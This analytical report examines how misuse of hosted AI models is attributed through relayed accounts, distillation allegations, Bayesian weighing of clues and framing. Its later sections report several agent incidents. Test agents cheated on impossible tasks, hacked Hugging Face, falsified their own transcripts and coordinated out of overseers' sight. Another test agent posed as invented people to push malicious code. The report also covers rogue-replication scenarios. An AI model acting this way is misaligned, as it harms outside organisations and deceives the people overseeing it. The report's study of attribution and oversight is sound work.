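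A single request of this kind looks harmless. Anthropic's sample prompt, which any office worker might write, asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back its conclusions with complete reasoning. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which was also unremarkable. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

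### What connected the accounts to the companies

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says connected the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and signs of common infrastructure; timing that fitted its public product roadmap |

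Anthropic also compared network addresses and, in some cases, heard from other companies that had seen the same users on their own platforms.

Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic show that one operator ran many accounts, but not who the operator was. Anthropic thinks the DeepSeek accounts were splitting traffic among themselves, as the accounts in a relay's pool do. The pattern would look much the same if DeepSeek had bought access from a relay with many other customers. The attribution to DeepSeek therefore depends mainly on the metadata that led to particular researchers.

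Anthropic doesn't say what that metadata was, so the strength of the evidence is hard to judge. The phrase "matched the public profiles" of senior Moonshot staff could describe a computer user name containing a researcher's full name, which would be strong evidence. It could also describe a Beijing time zone, which would fit millions of people, or something in between.

Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The switch alone proves little, because ordinary programmers also move quickly to new models. The match with MiniMax's product roadmap is better evidence. Anyone could read the roadmap, but an impostor would have had to send 13 million exchanges matching the skills and timing in it. Even at two cents each, those would have cost $260,000.

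OpenAI made a similar allegation the same month, in a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China. A repost of a Reuters story, *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation*, quotes OpenAI as having seen "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions. OpenAI was describing its own logs, so its allegation is separate evidence from Anthropic's. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that by late 2026 OpenAI had also linked people associated with Moonshot to part of an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning.

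Even perfect metadata can only identify a person, not show whether that person was working on a company project. A researcher at Moonshot might use Claude to fix his own code, as ByteDance's engineers did with subscriptions their employer reimbursed. The number and content of the requests can suggest a company project, since nobody needs millions of variations of one prompt for personal use. This argument is strong for MiniMax and weaker for DeepSeek, whose 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the total. A hundred engineers could produce that many in a few weeks of ordinary work, although ordinary work is unlikely to include weeks of asking Claude to grade answers.

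AI researcher Nathan Lambert called DeepSeek's use quite small in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and noted that Anthropic hadn't said whether it came through the API, the chat app or the coding tool. He thought it hard to know how much the three companies had used Claude or other American models without anyone noticing. The totals are therefore a minimum for what the companies did, if Anthropic attributed the accounts correctly. In September, according to VOA, Anthropic again said it had disrupted distillation efforts, which it attributed to several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot.

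### Other people's requests in the same pool

One relay network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic doesn't say whether these accounts are among the 24,000 it attributed to the three companies. If they are, most of the 24,000 also served unrelated customers.

The programmer in Chengdu with the bug in his shopping app could have been one of them. His request would reach Anthropic through the same accounts, and perhaps the same server, as MiniMax's requests. If Anthropic counted every exchange on those accounts, the 16 million exchanges include his. If it counted only requests that looked like distillation, it doesn't describe how it separated them from requests like his.

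Mixed traffic also makes network addresses less useful, since a relay usually hides its buyers' addresses. The metadata that led to DeepSeek's researchers in February must have been inside the requests or come from people who connected without a relay. A careful operator can avoid either mistake. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that US agencies have found operators now remove identifying information from requests, so similar metadata may be missing in future cases.

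Removing identifying metadata can also leave signs. The agencies' list of warning signs includes sudden changes in that metadata, accounts that run day and night, and new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately. These can reveal an account pool, but not who is renting it.

### Six companies and a government

On September 8, 2026, the NSA (the main US electronic spy agency), CISA (which handles civilian cyber defence) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The advisory names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), as well as the three companies in Anthropic's report. It accuses them of extracting billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

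It also lists which American models each company used and for what. Moonshot allegedly trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product. StepFun ran pools of employee accounts, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

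Some of the advisory's claims go beyond what a developer could normally learn from its own logs, such as which of a Chinese company's models the answers were used to train. The agencies may therefore have had intelligence or information from inside the companies. Other claims closely match what Anthropic had already published, including MiniMax's switch to a new model within 24 hours and DeepSeek's requests for step-by-step reasoning. On those points, the advisory may be repeating Anthropic's evidence rather than confirming it.

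The section that names the companies gives findings without the records behind them, and some of its details conflict. The agencies say DeepSeek used a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. R1 appeared in January 2025, before any of the Claude models listed. DeepSeek updated R1 and V3 later that year, which may explain why the list includes newer models, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period the agencies give.

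Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so training on its answers requires no OpenAI account and breaks no regional restriction. These problems don't show that the main accusations are wrong, but they suggest that the lists were compiled less carefully than their precision implies.

"Likely with Chinese government awareness" means only that officials probably knew. US agencies use stronger phrases for other cases. CISA describes some Chinese hackers as state-sponsored, and in October 2026 NSA (2026) announced an advisory on "Chinese Government-linked" ones. In US intelligence analysis, "likely" conventionally means a probability of 55–80%, so if the agencies used the word that way, they allowed at least a 20% chance that officials didn't know.

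SecureWorld notes that the agencies offer no direct evidence of state direction or coordination. There is some public evidence that officials knew about distillation in general. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and found that Beijing was encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. That does not show that officials knew a particular company had used 24,000 false accounts for distillation.

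This distinction is often lost as a claim spreads. A White House memo of April 2026, quoted by Lawfare, accused "foreign entities, principally based in China". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* called them "China-backed actors". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice in the September advisory as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by leaders in Beijing, which implies more than awareness. The false accounts had provided no new evidence about the Chinese government in the meantime.

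### Denials and doubts

China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also called distillation a common practice that American companies use too. In the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that the ministry said the claims had no legal basis. Calling the accusations groundless and calling distillation common are separate defences, and the ministry doesn't say whether the companies distilled American models.

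Chinese officials had been more flexible in private. A US official told Reuters that, at a July meeting with US officials in Chengdu, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no firm commitments.

The companies have said little. TechInformed found no public reply from the three that Anthropic accused in February. In September DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP, and Moonshot declined to comment to AFP, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Companies stay silent for many reasons, including legal advice, so their silence is weak evidence either way. Moonshot has told Chinese media that the improvements in Kimi K3 came from changes to the model's architecture, not distillation, VOA reports. Even if that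 is true, its staff could have collected Claude's answers through false accounts.

Outsiders have had the most to examine in the case of Kimi K3. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's science and technology office, wrote that the government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Fable for K3, but he didn't publish it. Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers had pointed to the lack of evidence.

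Others doubted that Moonshot had enough time to train K3 on Fable's answers. K3 appeared on July 16, only 15 days after the release date that ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) gives for Fable. But Fable 5 had been available for part of June, before Anthropic switched it off under the government's order, so Moonshot may have had longer. It could also have used Fable's answers only in the final stage of training, which needs far less data than the rest.

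K3's answers provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's logs. Soon after its release, people shared a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then found that it did so in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This is good evidence that K3's training data included text written by Claude, but much weaker evidence of how Moonshot got that text. Moonshot could have used false accounts, bought a relay's logs or downloaded a public collection of Claude's reasoning.

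Commentators also disagree about what the companies would gain. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert accepts that DeepSeek and others used Claude in a reinforcement learning process, but says this doesn't mean it improved their models much. An investor who writes the blog Interconnected suggests that the three companies named in February had a motive because they were all independent laboratories that struggled to get good training data. That explanation is a weaker fit for Alibaba, which the agencies added in September.

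The doubts about the evidence bear directly on who ran the accounts, unlike those about how much distillation helped. Anthropic published its conclusions but not the logs behind them, which matters because it competes with all six companies and supports export controls on chips. The best reason to believe the accusation is that OpenAI, Reuters' documents and K3's answers all support it without relying on Anthropic's account records.

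### How much is a false record worth?

Investigators can estimate how much a clue should change their minds, and the same calculation shows why bought accounts weaken attribution so much. The following example is invented.

Someone has used a Claude account to break into a port's computers. Investigators suspect state A, which has attacked ports in the past. Before looking at the account, they put the probability that A is responsible at 20%, with the other 80% split among other states, criminals and software acting without anyone's orders.

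The customer record points to a company in state A. To weigh this clue, the investigators divide the probability of finding it if A was responsible by the probability of finding it if A was not. The result is the likelihood ratio. If 32% of A's operations would leave such a record, compared with 2% of everybody else's, the ratio is 16.

The next step is easier in odds than in percentages. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The customer record multiplies those odds by 16, which gives 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

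Now suppose that anyone can buy an account in a stranger's name. State A buys accounts in other countries, so only 12% of its operations leave a record pointing to it. Other attackers sometimes end up with accounts registered in state A, deliberately or because those were the cheapest, so 8% of their operations leave such a record too. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the odds become 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375. The same record now raises the probability only from 20% to about 27%.

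A record pointing to A could even count in A's favour. If A's agents were so careful that only 4% of their operations left such a record, the ratio would be 0.5 and the probability that A was responsible would fall to 11%.

Then the investigators find metadata that doesn't come from the sign-up form. The requests came from an unusual program that appears in 60% of A's operations and 3% of other people's, a ratio of 20. If this clue is independent of the customer record, they can multiply the odds again, this time by 20. That gives 0.375 × 20 = 7.5, or a probability of about 88%.

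Anthropic did something similar in February, when it treated the sign-up details as nearly worthless and relied on evidence that the users hadn't meant to provide.

### When one person can plant both clues

The investigators could multiply by 20 only because they assumed the two clues were independent. That is, they assumed that among attackers other than A, those with a record pointing to A were no more likely than the rest to use the program. This assumption fails if someone set out to frame A, because a person who buys an account in A's name for that purpose will probably also use A's software.

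Suppose that half of the misleading records come from attackers who want A blamed, and that these attackers also copy the program 80% of the time. In the other half, the program still appears 3% of the time. It then appears in 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 3% = 41.5% of the cases where the record points to A but A is innocent, compared with 60% of A's own operations. The ratio is now 60 divided by 41.5, or about 1.4, and the probability falls from 88% to 35%.

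| What the investigators assume | Probability that A is responsible |
|---|---|
| No account evidence yet | 20% |
| Record points to A, and accounts are hard to fake | 80% |
| Record points to A, and anyone can buy such an account | 27% |
| The same, plus independent metadata | 88% |
| The same, but one in ten misleading records is a deliberate frame | 68% |
| The same, but half of them are | 35% |

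Even if only one misleading record in ten comes from someone framing A, the probability that A is responsible drops by 20 points.

Clues about a buyer's location can depend on each other even when nobody intends to deceive. A relay operator in state A may use local accounts, local cards and a program popular there, all of which will point to A whichever country the buyer is in. An investigator who treats them as separate clues is counting evidence of the same operator several times.

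Attackers do sometimes plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained a forged fragment that resembled the work of North Korean hackers. Researchers noticed that the fragment didn't match the rest of the code, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

Misleading network addresses are more common. In August 2026 the FBI seized tools belonging to QTFY, a Chinese hacking group that sent traffic through hacked household devices and rented servers. The traffic seemed to come from outside China, and sometimes from inside the victim's own network, according to ExecutiveGov's *FBI Issues Warning, Seizes Tools Owned by QTFY Hacking Group*. QTFY was hiding its origin rather than framing anyone, but investigators who trusted the address would have suspected the device's owner. Identifying the tools wouldn't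 have shown who was behind an attack either, because QTFY sold its capabilities to clients, reportedly including China's security ministry and army.

An investigator can test whether two clues are independent by asking whether one person could have controlled both. Whoever sets up an account can choose its name, card, network address and time zone, and the software that sends the requests, so all of these can be false together. A log from a second AI company protects against a mistake by the first, but not against someone who used the same disguise on both platforms. It is much harder to plant evidence in a bank's records, in another company's finished product, or on a relay's server before a court seizes it.

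By this test, framing is unlikely to explain the February campaigns. Someone would have had to imitate researchers at two companies and generate millions of exchanges suited to three companies' needs, with little to gain. Any mistakes more likely came from misreading the records, for example by counting other relay customers' requests or treating employees' own use as a company project. Someone who attacks a port has more reason to let another country take the blame, and needs only a few convincing requests.

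### How sure is sure enough?

A ban requires the least evidence about who the user is. Anthropic can close an account because its details are false or because the user is in a country it doesn't serve, without identifying the user. The investigators' 27% would be more than enough. Anthropic sometimes bans customers by mistake, and they may lose a paid subscription, but it can restore the account if they appeal successfully.

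A lawsuit can begin against unidentified defendants, but it eventually has to name somebody. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over the stolen Azure keys and used the court's powers to find out who some of them were. To win a civil case in the United States, a company generally has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. A claim that was 80% likely to be true would pass that test, but only if the evidence could go before the court, where the other side's experts could examine the metadata. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts don't put a number on this, but convicting whenever guilt was 88% likely would mean convicting the wrong party in about one of every eight such cases.

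Even if a company proved who ran the accounts, it might not win a lawsuit. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, as Reuters notes, so the company would probably have to rely on the broken terms of service, the false sign-ups or a claim of stolen intellectual property, which a court might not accept.

No court decides how sure a government must be before it publicly accuses another. It can accuse on secret evidence that it never has to disclose, as Kratsios did with Moonshot. The accusation is hard to take back, and the accused country may retaliate. To raise the investigators' probability from 27% to 95%, the metadata would need a likelihood ratio of about 51, and to reach 99% it would need about 264. Both figures assume that nobody could have planted the metadata.

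Accusing a state over a company's conduct requires a further inference. If investigators are 90% sure which company ran the accounts, and 65% sure that, if they are right, its government knew, the probability that both are true is about 59%. An official who says with 90% confidence that the government knew is overstating the case.

Governments don't decide what to do on evidence alone. The United States considered blacklisting DeepSeek for helping China's military and intelligence services, but held back to avoid raising tensions before a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping (Collins, 2026, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*). In July the US Treasury secretary said that blacklisting was "on the table" for distillation as well. It hadn't happened by mid-October (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

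In November the United States introduced a rule restricting certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power remotely to companies headquartered in China, VOA reports. Officials can apply it without proving that a company distilled a model or linking the company to a Claude account. But they must know where the customer's headquarters are, and a shell company can hide that from a data centre as easily as from an AI developer.

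## Could such accounts hide activity that no human directed?

The investigators in the invented port case did not rule out software acting without anyone's orders. In a real case in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI could tell because the agents were running on its own systems and it had the instructions its staff had given them. If the same requests had come through a stolen key or a relay, OpenAI would have had only a stranger's name on the account and a log that looked like a hacker's.

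An agent, a program that works through a task with a model's help, can take hundreds of steps while its user is asleep. An agent that relies on a developer's hosted model needs a working credential for every step, so its requests are always made under some account, whether or not a person is directing it.

### Four explanations for one attack

Suppose someone copies a hospital's patient files, and Anthropic traces the requests behind the attack to the account that the student in Manila opened for a relay. At least four explanations would fit.

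An intelligence officer may have bought access from the relay and told an agent to get the files. A criminal may have done the same to demand a ransom. Or a programmer may have asked an agent to find realistic sample data for an appointment app, and the agent may have found a working hospital password on a public website and used it. An agent may also have obtained the access itself. Its key could have stopped working while it was doing a job for somebody else, and it could have found a key that one of the relay's buyers had leaked and used that to continue.

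| Who was behind it | Anthropic's log | The relay's log | The machine running the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence officer | The student's account, the relay's server, and a request for the hospital's files, perhaps presented as an authorised security test | A buyer number, a payment, and a network address that may be false | Written orders, a list of targets, files from other operations |
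| Criminal | The same | The same | Written orders, ransom notes or messages to buyers |
| Agent that exceeded the programmer's task | The student's account, the relay's server, a request for sample data, then many steps, in one of which the hospital first appears | A buyer with a history of ordinary programming work | The original request and a record of the agent's commands |
| Agent that found a key | The student's account, the relay's server, and a run that starts partway through a job | The buyer who leaked the key, with an unfamiliar address | The agent's program, on a machine whose owner gave it a different job |

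Anthropic would struggle most to tell the officer from the criminal, because their requests could be identical and the difference lies in what they do with the files. The two stray agents would also look much alike, since both would leave a long run of commands with hardly any human writing. The agent with the leaked key would seem to start in the middle of a job, but so would a programmer who had just switched to this relay from another.

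To assign blame, investigators mainly need to tell whether a person directed the activity or an agent strayed on its own. An officer who wanted to be able to blame the agent could ask it for sample data, add that real records from one particular city would be ideal, and leave the rest to it. A small number of human messages doesn't show that no one was directing the agent, since the Chinese group GTG-1002 left most of its work to the model.

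The relay's log would help less than it did with the three buyers in Chengdu, Tehran and Toronto, because it can show which buyer's key sent the request but not whether the buyer knew what the agent was doing. To learn that, investigators would probably need to examine the machine running the agent, which they can't find without the relay's help.

### Who mentioned the hospital first?

Anthropic can check where the hospital first appears in the text. If a person named it in the opening request, somebody chose the target. If it first appears in a command that the model wrote after a harmless request, the agent probably strayed from that request.

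This test can still work when a relay spreads an agent's requests over a pool of accounts, because the agent resends the conversation at every step. Even if the relay spread 200 steps over 40 accounts, the last request might still contain everything back to the opening line, so Anthropic would need to have kept only one late request. However, some programs shorten the conversation to save money, which would remove the early part.

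However, the user's program sends that copy of the conversation, and the user or the relay could have edited it, including the model's answers. Anthropic could check the copy against its own logs if it had linked the other accounts and less than 30 days had passed. Without that check, a harmless opening line is weak evidence.

### Four days without a culprit

The agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, and the company detected the intrusion itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and could explain how the intruder got in, but it didn't know which model the agents used or who had started them. It suspected either a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely downloadable model without safeguards.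 It reported the attack to law enforcement and named no person, group or country as responsible.

Neither guess was quite right. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards on its own models to measure how well they could hack.

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research network, but nothing about it pointed to Hugging Face. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. That was correct, but it left open who, if anyone, was using the agent.

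The same day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in somebody else's account on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

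The match therefore came four days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Both companies cooperated, and each had evidence the other needed. The server's name might have shortened the search, but OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first noticed it.

The agents used other people's Hugging Face accounts. On July 10, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and passed them to the others. Hugging Face's customer records would therefore have led an investigator to those users first, just as a stolen OpenAI key leads to the web designer. The agents also used accounts on four other services, one of them to forward their traffic. So exposed accounts did help hide activity that no human had directed, but they were accounts at the victim and other websites, not at the AI developer.

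Hugging Face's investigation shows that the text of a request proves little about the sender's intent. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the developers' safety filters blocked their requests, which had to include real attack commands and so resembled an attacker's. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines.

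OpenAI was slow to understand its own records. On June 27, its staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of hacking test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, staff found that someone had taken control of an internal server that supplied software to the agents. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed the tests on July 7. It had identified the right user and machines and had the full text, but it still needed an outside victim to see how far the agents had gone.

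### What it took to show that nobody gave the order

OpenAI had an interest in calling the attack unintended, so outside confirmation matters. It let two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt, who had also examined Kimi K3, investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings.

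They relied mainly on two sources. One was a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised inside OpenAI's network, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the reasoning the models wrote before acting. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. To check that the transcripts were reasonably complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

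This evidence let them compare what people had asked for with what the agents did. The instructions told each agent to break into a practice target through one specific weakness, which was impossible for perhaps 30–40% of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another on the message board and attacked Hugging Face for clues about how the test was scored. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

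The case that no human ordered the attack is strong, but the investigation had real limits:

- OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions without the report saying so.
- There was far too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught one.
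- The agents had been working on ways to falsify their own transcripts, because they expected a grader to read them. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, an agent had succeeded in making the record show a different command from the one it ran. All the examples that the investigators found were small tests.

Investigators usually treat a machine's log as better evidence than a suspect's word. If an agent can change the log, they need another record that the agent couldn't reach. When the agent runs on a hosted model, the developer's record of its requests can serve this purpose, provided that someone works out which account the agent used.

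The message board also makes it harder to tell whether a human gave the orders. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE with a suffix, took on the role of coordinator and wrote about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random, and nine had received work that traced back to it. Someone who saw only one of those nine agents' logs would find clear instructions and might reasonably suppose that a person had written them.

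If the agents had used a relay, the developer would have had access to the prompts and answers for a while, but not to the message board or the agents' machines. It also would have had no colleagues who knew what the original instructions were for.

### False people, real customer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

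In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them, so several agents and no person could be behind a single GitHub account.

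GitHub's account records were false, but identification was quick because the institute controlled the machines and was a real customer that Anthropic and OpenAI had trusted to test models with some filters switched off. The activity began on July 25. On July 28, the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. Within about an hour, staff had found the malicious code and shut everything down.

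Other developers had similar cases. On July 30, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. According to DHInsights, a malicious software package ran on 15 real systems in one of these cases. DHInsights also reported that Meta disclosed in early August that one of its models had breached an outside company. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's tests went back to April, so Anthropic may not have recognised some of the intrusions for about three months, even though it had started the agents.

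In all of these incidents, the organisation that started the agent could say afterwards that the agent was its own. Not all the agents ran on a developer's systems, since AISI used its own research machines, but none reached its model through a stolen or resold account. This doesn't show that undirected activity through such accounts is rare, because people learn of undirected activity when somebody has the instructions and can compare them with what happened. Without the instructions, people would probably take the same activity for a crime by an unknown hacker.

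If the agent on GitHub were running on the web designer's stolen key, Anthropic's customer record would list the designer, and GitHub's would list people who don't exist. The text would show a model inventing characters to push harmful code on a stranger, which is also what a criminal's use of Claude looks like. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside tests, but such activity could have gone unrecognised.

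### Three weeks on METR's key

A theft at METR gives some idea of how long an agent that no human directs might keep running on a stolen key. METR (2026) reports that in March someone took an API key from a server that one of its researchers had accidentally left open to the internet. The thief got the key by asking an agent on the server to reveal it, then used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

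METR explains why it didn't notice the extra use at first. It runs large tests on AI models, so heavy use and strange error messages were normal. The developer had given it free credits, so no bill arrived, and it couldn't set a spending limit on the key. METR eventually spotted the extra use and told the developer, which suggests that the developer hadn't seen anything wrong.

METR suspects that its key was stolen by someone who searches newly registered websites for exposed keys, and nothing in its account suggests an agent acting alone. But such an agent would have been harder to notice on that key than the thief was, because a model developer expects an organisation that tests agents to send long, odd, automated runs, some of them about hacking. If the agent had attacked a hospital, the obvious conclusion would have been that a METR experiment had gone wrong.

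### Could an agent get its own account?

The idea that an agent might obtain its own access predates these incidents. In November 2024, METR described a scenario it called rogue replication, in which agents escape their developer's control, earn money (for example, through email fraud), use it to rent computers and run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale with more capable models.

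In that scenario, the agents have a copy of the model itself, so no developer can cut them off. But copying a frontier model means stealing a huge and closely guarded set of files. Agents using stolen or resold accounts would not need to do this. The program that runs an agent is small enough to copy to any machine, and each copy can call the developer's model as long as it has a key. These agents would depend on the developer for every step, but they would use accounts in other people's names.

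AISI has measured some of the necessary skills with RepliBench, whose tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on the 11 tasks that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power and worse at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

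These are simplified versions of real tasks, and AISI thought at the time that models were unlikely to manage the real ones. It also points out that an agent would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. If five steps each had a 60% chance of success and any failure ended the attempt, an agent would complete all five about 8% of the time. An agent that could retry would do better, at least until a failure attracted attention.

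The results are now more than a year old, and agents have since done part of this on the real internet. OpenAI's agents found working credentials, took over a customer's workspace at a cloud company called Modal and used it as a base. AISI's agents created accounts for invented people. But Hugging Face rejected some attempts by OpenAI's agents as bot traffic because they came from an OpenAI server, and some of the agents' requests for private data went unanswered.

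Finding an exposed password is much easier than passing a face scan, and RepliBench doesn't show that a model could pass the one Anthropic uses. But an agent might not need to pass it, because brokers already sell accounts that a real person has verified, and relays don't require a face scan. An agent with a little cryptocurrency would look to a seller like any other anonymous customer. It is unclear whether any agent has bought access this way, and sellers would have little reason to check whether a customer is human.

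An AI agent could have a motive to use somebody else's key even if it had no wish to escape. Podcast host Robert Wiblin, discussing an earlier METR study, points out that training rewards models for solving a problem by whatever means they can find, or for convincing people that they have solved it. An agent that runs short of computing power partway through a job might therefore use the key to finish it.

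### Reasons to expect a person

A stray agent on a hosted model stops when the developer closes its account, unless it has another key. OpenAI had shut down all work involving the main model family by July 23, apart from one copy that it found and stopped on July 29. It could do this because it knew which model was responsible and where it was running. A relay weakens this protection because it moves its buyers to a new account after each ban, and an agent using the relay would be moved too, without doing anything.

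Cost is a better reason for doubt, because long runs are expensive. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents working at once, some for several days, and Wijk and his colleagues used roughly $400,000 of free credits just to analyse it. An agent with no budget would need to steal access on that scale or buy it at a discount. One relay advertised access at 2% of list price, which would bring a $1,000 run down to $20. But cheap relays sometimes supply a weaker model under a false name, and an agent that depended on the stronger model might then fail.

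Most importantly, a person had started every agent in the known incidents, and had usually asked it to hack something with the safeguards reduced. Ordinary customers don't ask for hacking or reduced safeguards. All 37 cases in Anthropic's September report involve people using Claude for their own purposes. Anthropic was looking for such people, so we can't tell from the report how often agents stray. Still, if someone attacked a hospital through a relay, a human attacker would be by far the most likely explanation. The next most likely would be an agent that had exceeded the task someone gave it, and an agent that had obtained an access key on its own would be much less likely than either.

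A human attacker and an overstepping agent may become harder to tell apart as more customers leave agents to work unattended with access to their passwords. It will also become easier for a guilty user to blame the agent.

### Blaming the wrong state

Investigators can go wrong by leaving out even an unlikely explanation. Suppose that, before examining a break-in, they should assign a 60% probability to criminals, 30% to a hostile state and 10% to a stray agent. They then learn that nobody has demanded a ransom or tried to sell the data. Suppose this is true of one in ten criminal break-ins, but of every break-in by a state or a stray agent. The relative weights become 6 for criminals, 30 for a state and 10 for an agent, so the probability is now 65% for a state and 22% for an agent.

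Investigators who never considered a stray agent would divide the remaining 36 parts between the state and the criminals, and give the state a probability of 83%. The figures are invented, but the mistake is a natural one because the lack of a ransom demand is a traditional sign of espionage, and an agent trying to pass a test would have no reason to demand one either.

Other clues would also suggest a human attacker. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used previously unknown software flaws, worked through a weekend and took over several groups of servers in less than a day. Not long ago, that skill alone would have suggested a government. If the agents had also used a relay, their account might have belonged to someone in a hostile country simply because accounts there were cheap. An agent can use a leaked key whatever its owner's nationality, so the name on the key identifies only the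 person who failed to protect it.

A government accused of an attack would deny it whether or not it was involved. An innocent government couldn't prove its innocence, because the records that would clear it belong to an AI developer, which may be in the accusing country and may not know its model was involved. OpenAI found out after four days because its agents had also set off an alarm inside the company. An agent working for an unknown customer of a relay would set off no such alarm, and the developer might delete the recorded text before anyone asked for it. Meanwhile, the accused country could face sanctions or a cyberattack in retaliation.

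People could also make the opposite mistake and blame an agent for an attack that a government ordered. A government caught attacking a port could say that a contractor's agent had exceeded its instructions. After July 2026, nobody can dismiss that explanation as absurd. OpenAI supported the same explanation by giving outsiders the agents' instructions and transcripts. A government that offers it without similar records has given no evidence for it.

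## What would tie usage to a real customer again, and at what cost?

If the name on an account reliably belonged to the person using it, investigators could more easily tell whether a government was responsible for misuse. Developers, security companies and governments have proposed several ways to restore that link. Most would make it clearer who opened or paid for an account, but few would reveal who was using it, and almost none would reveal who decided what to do with it.

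### Asking for a face more often

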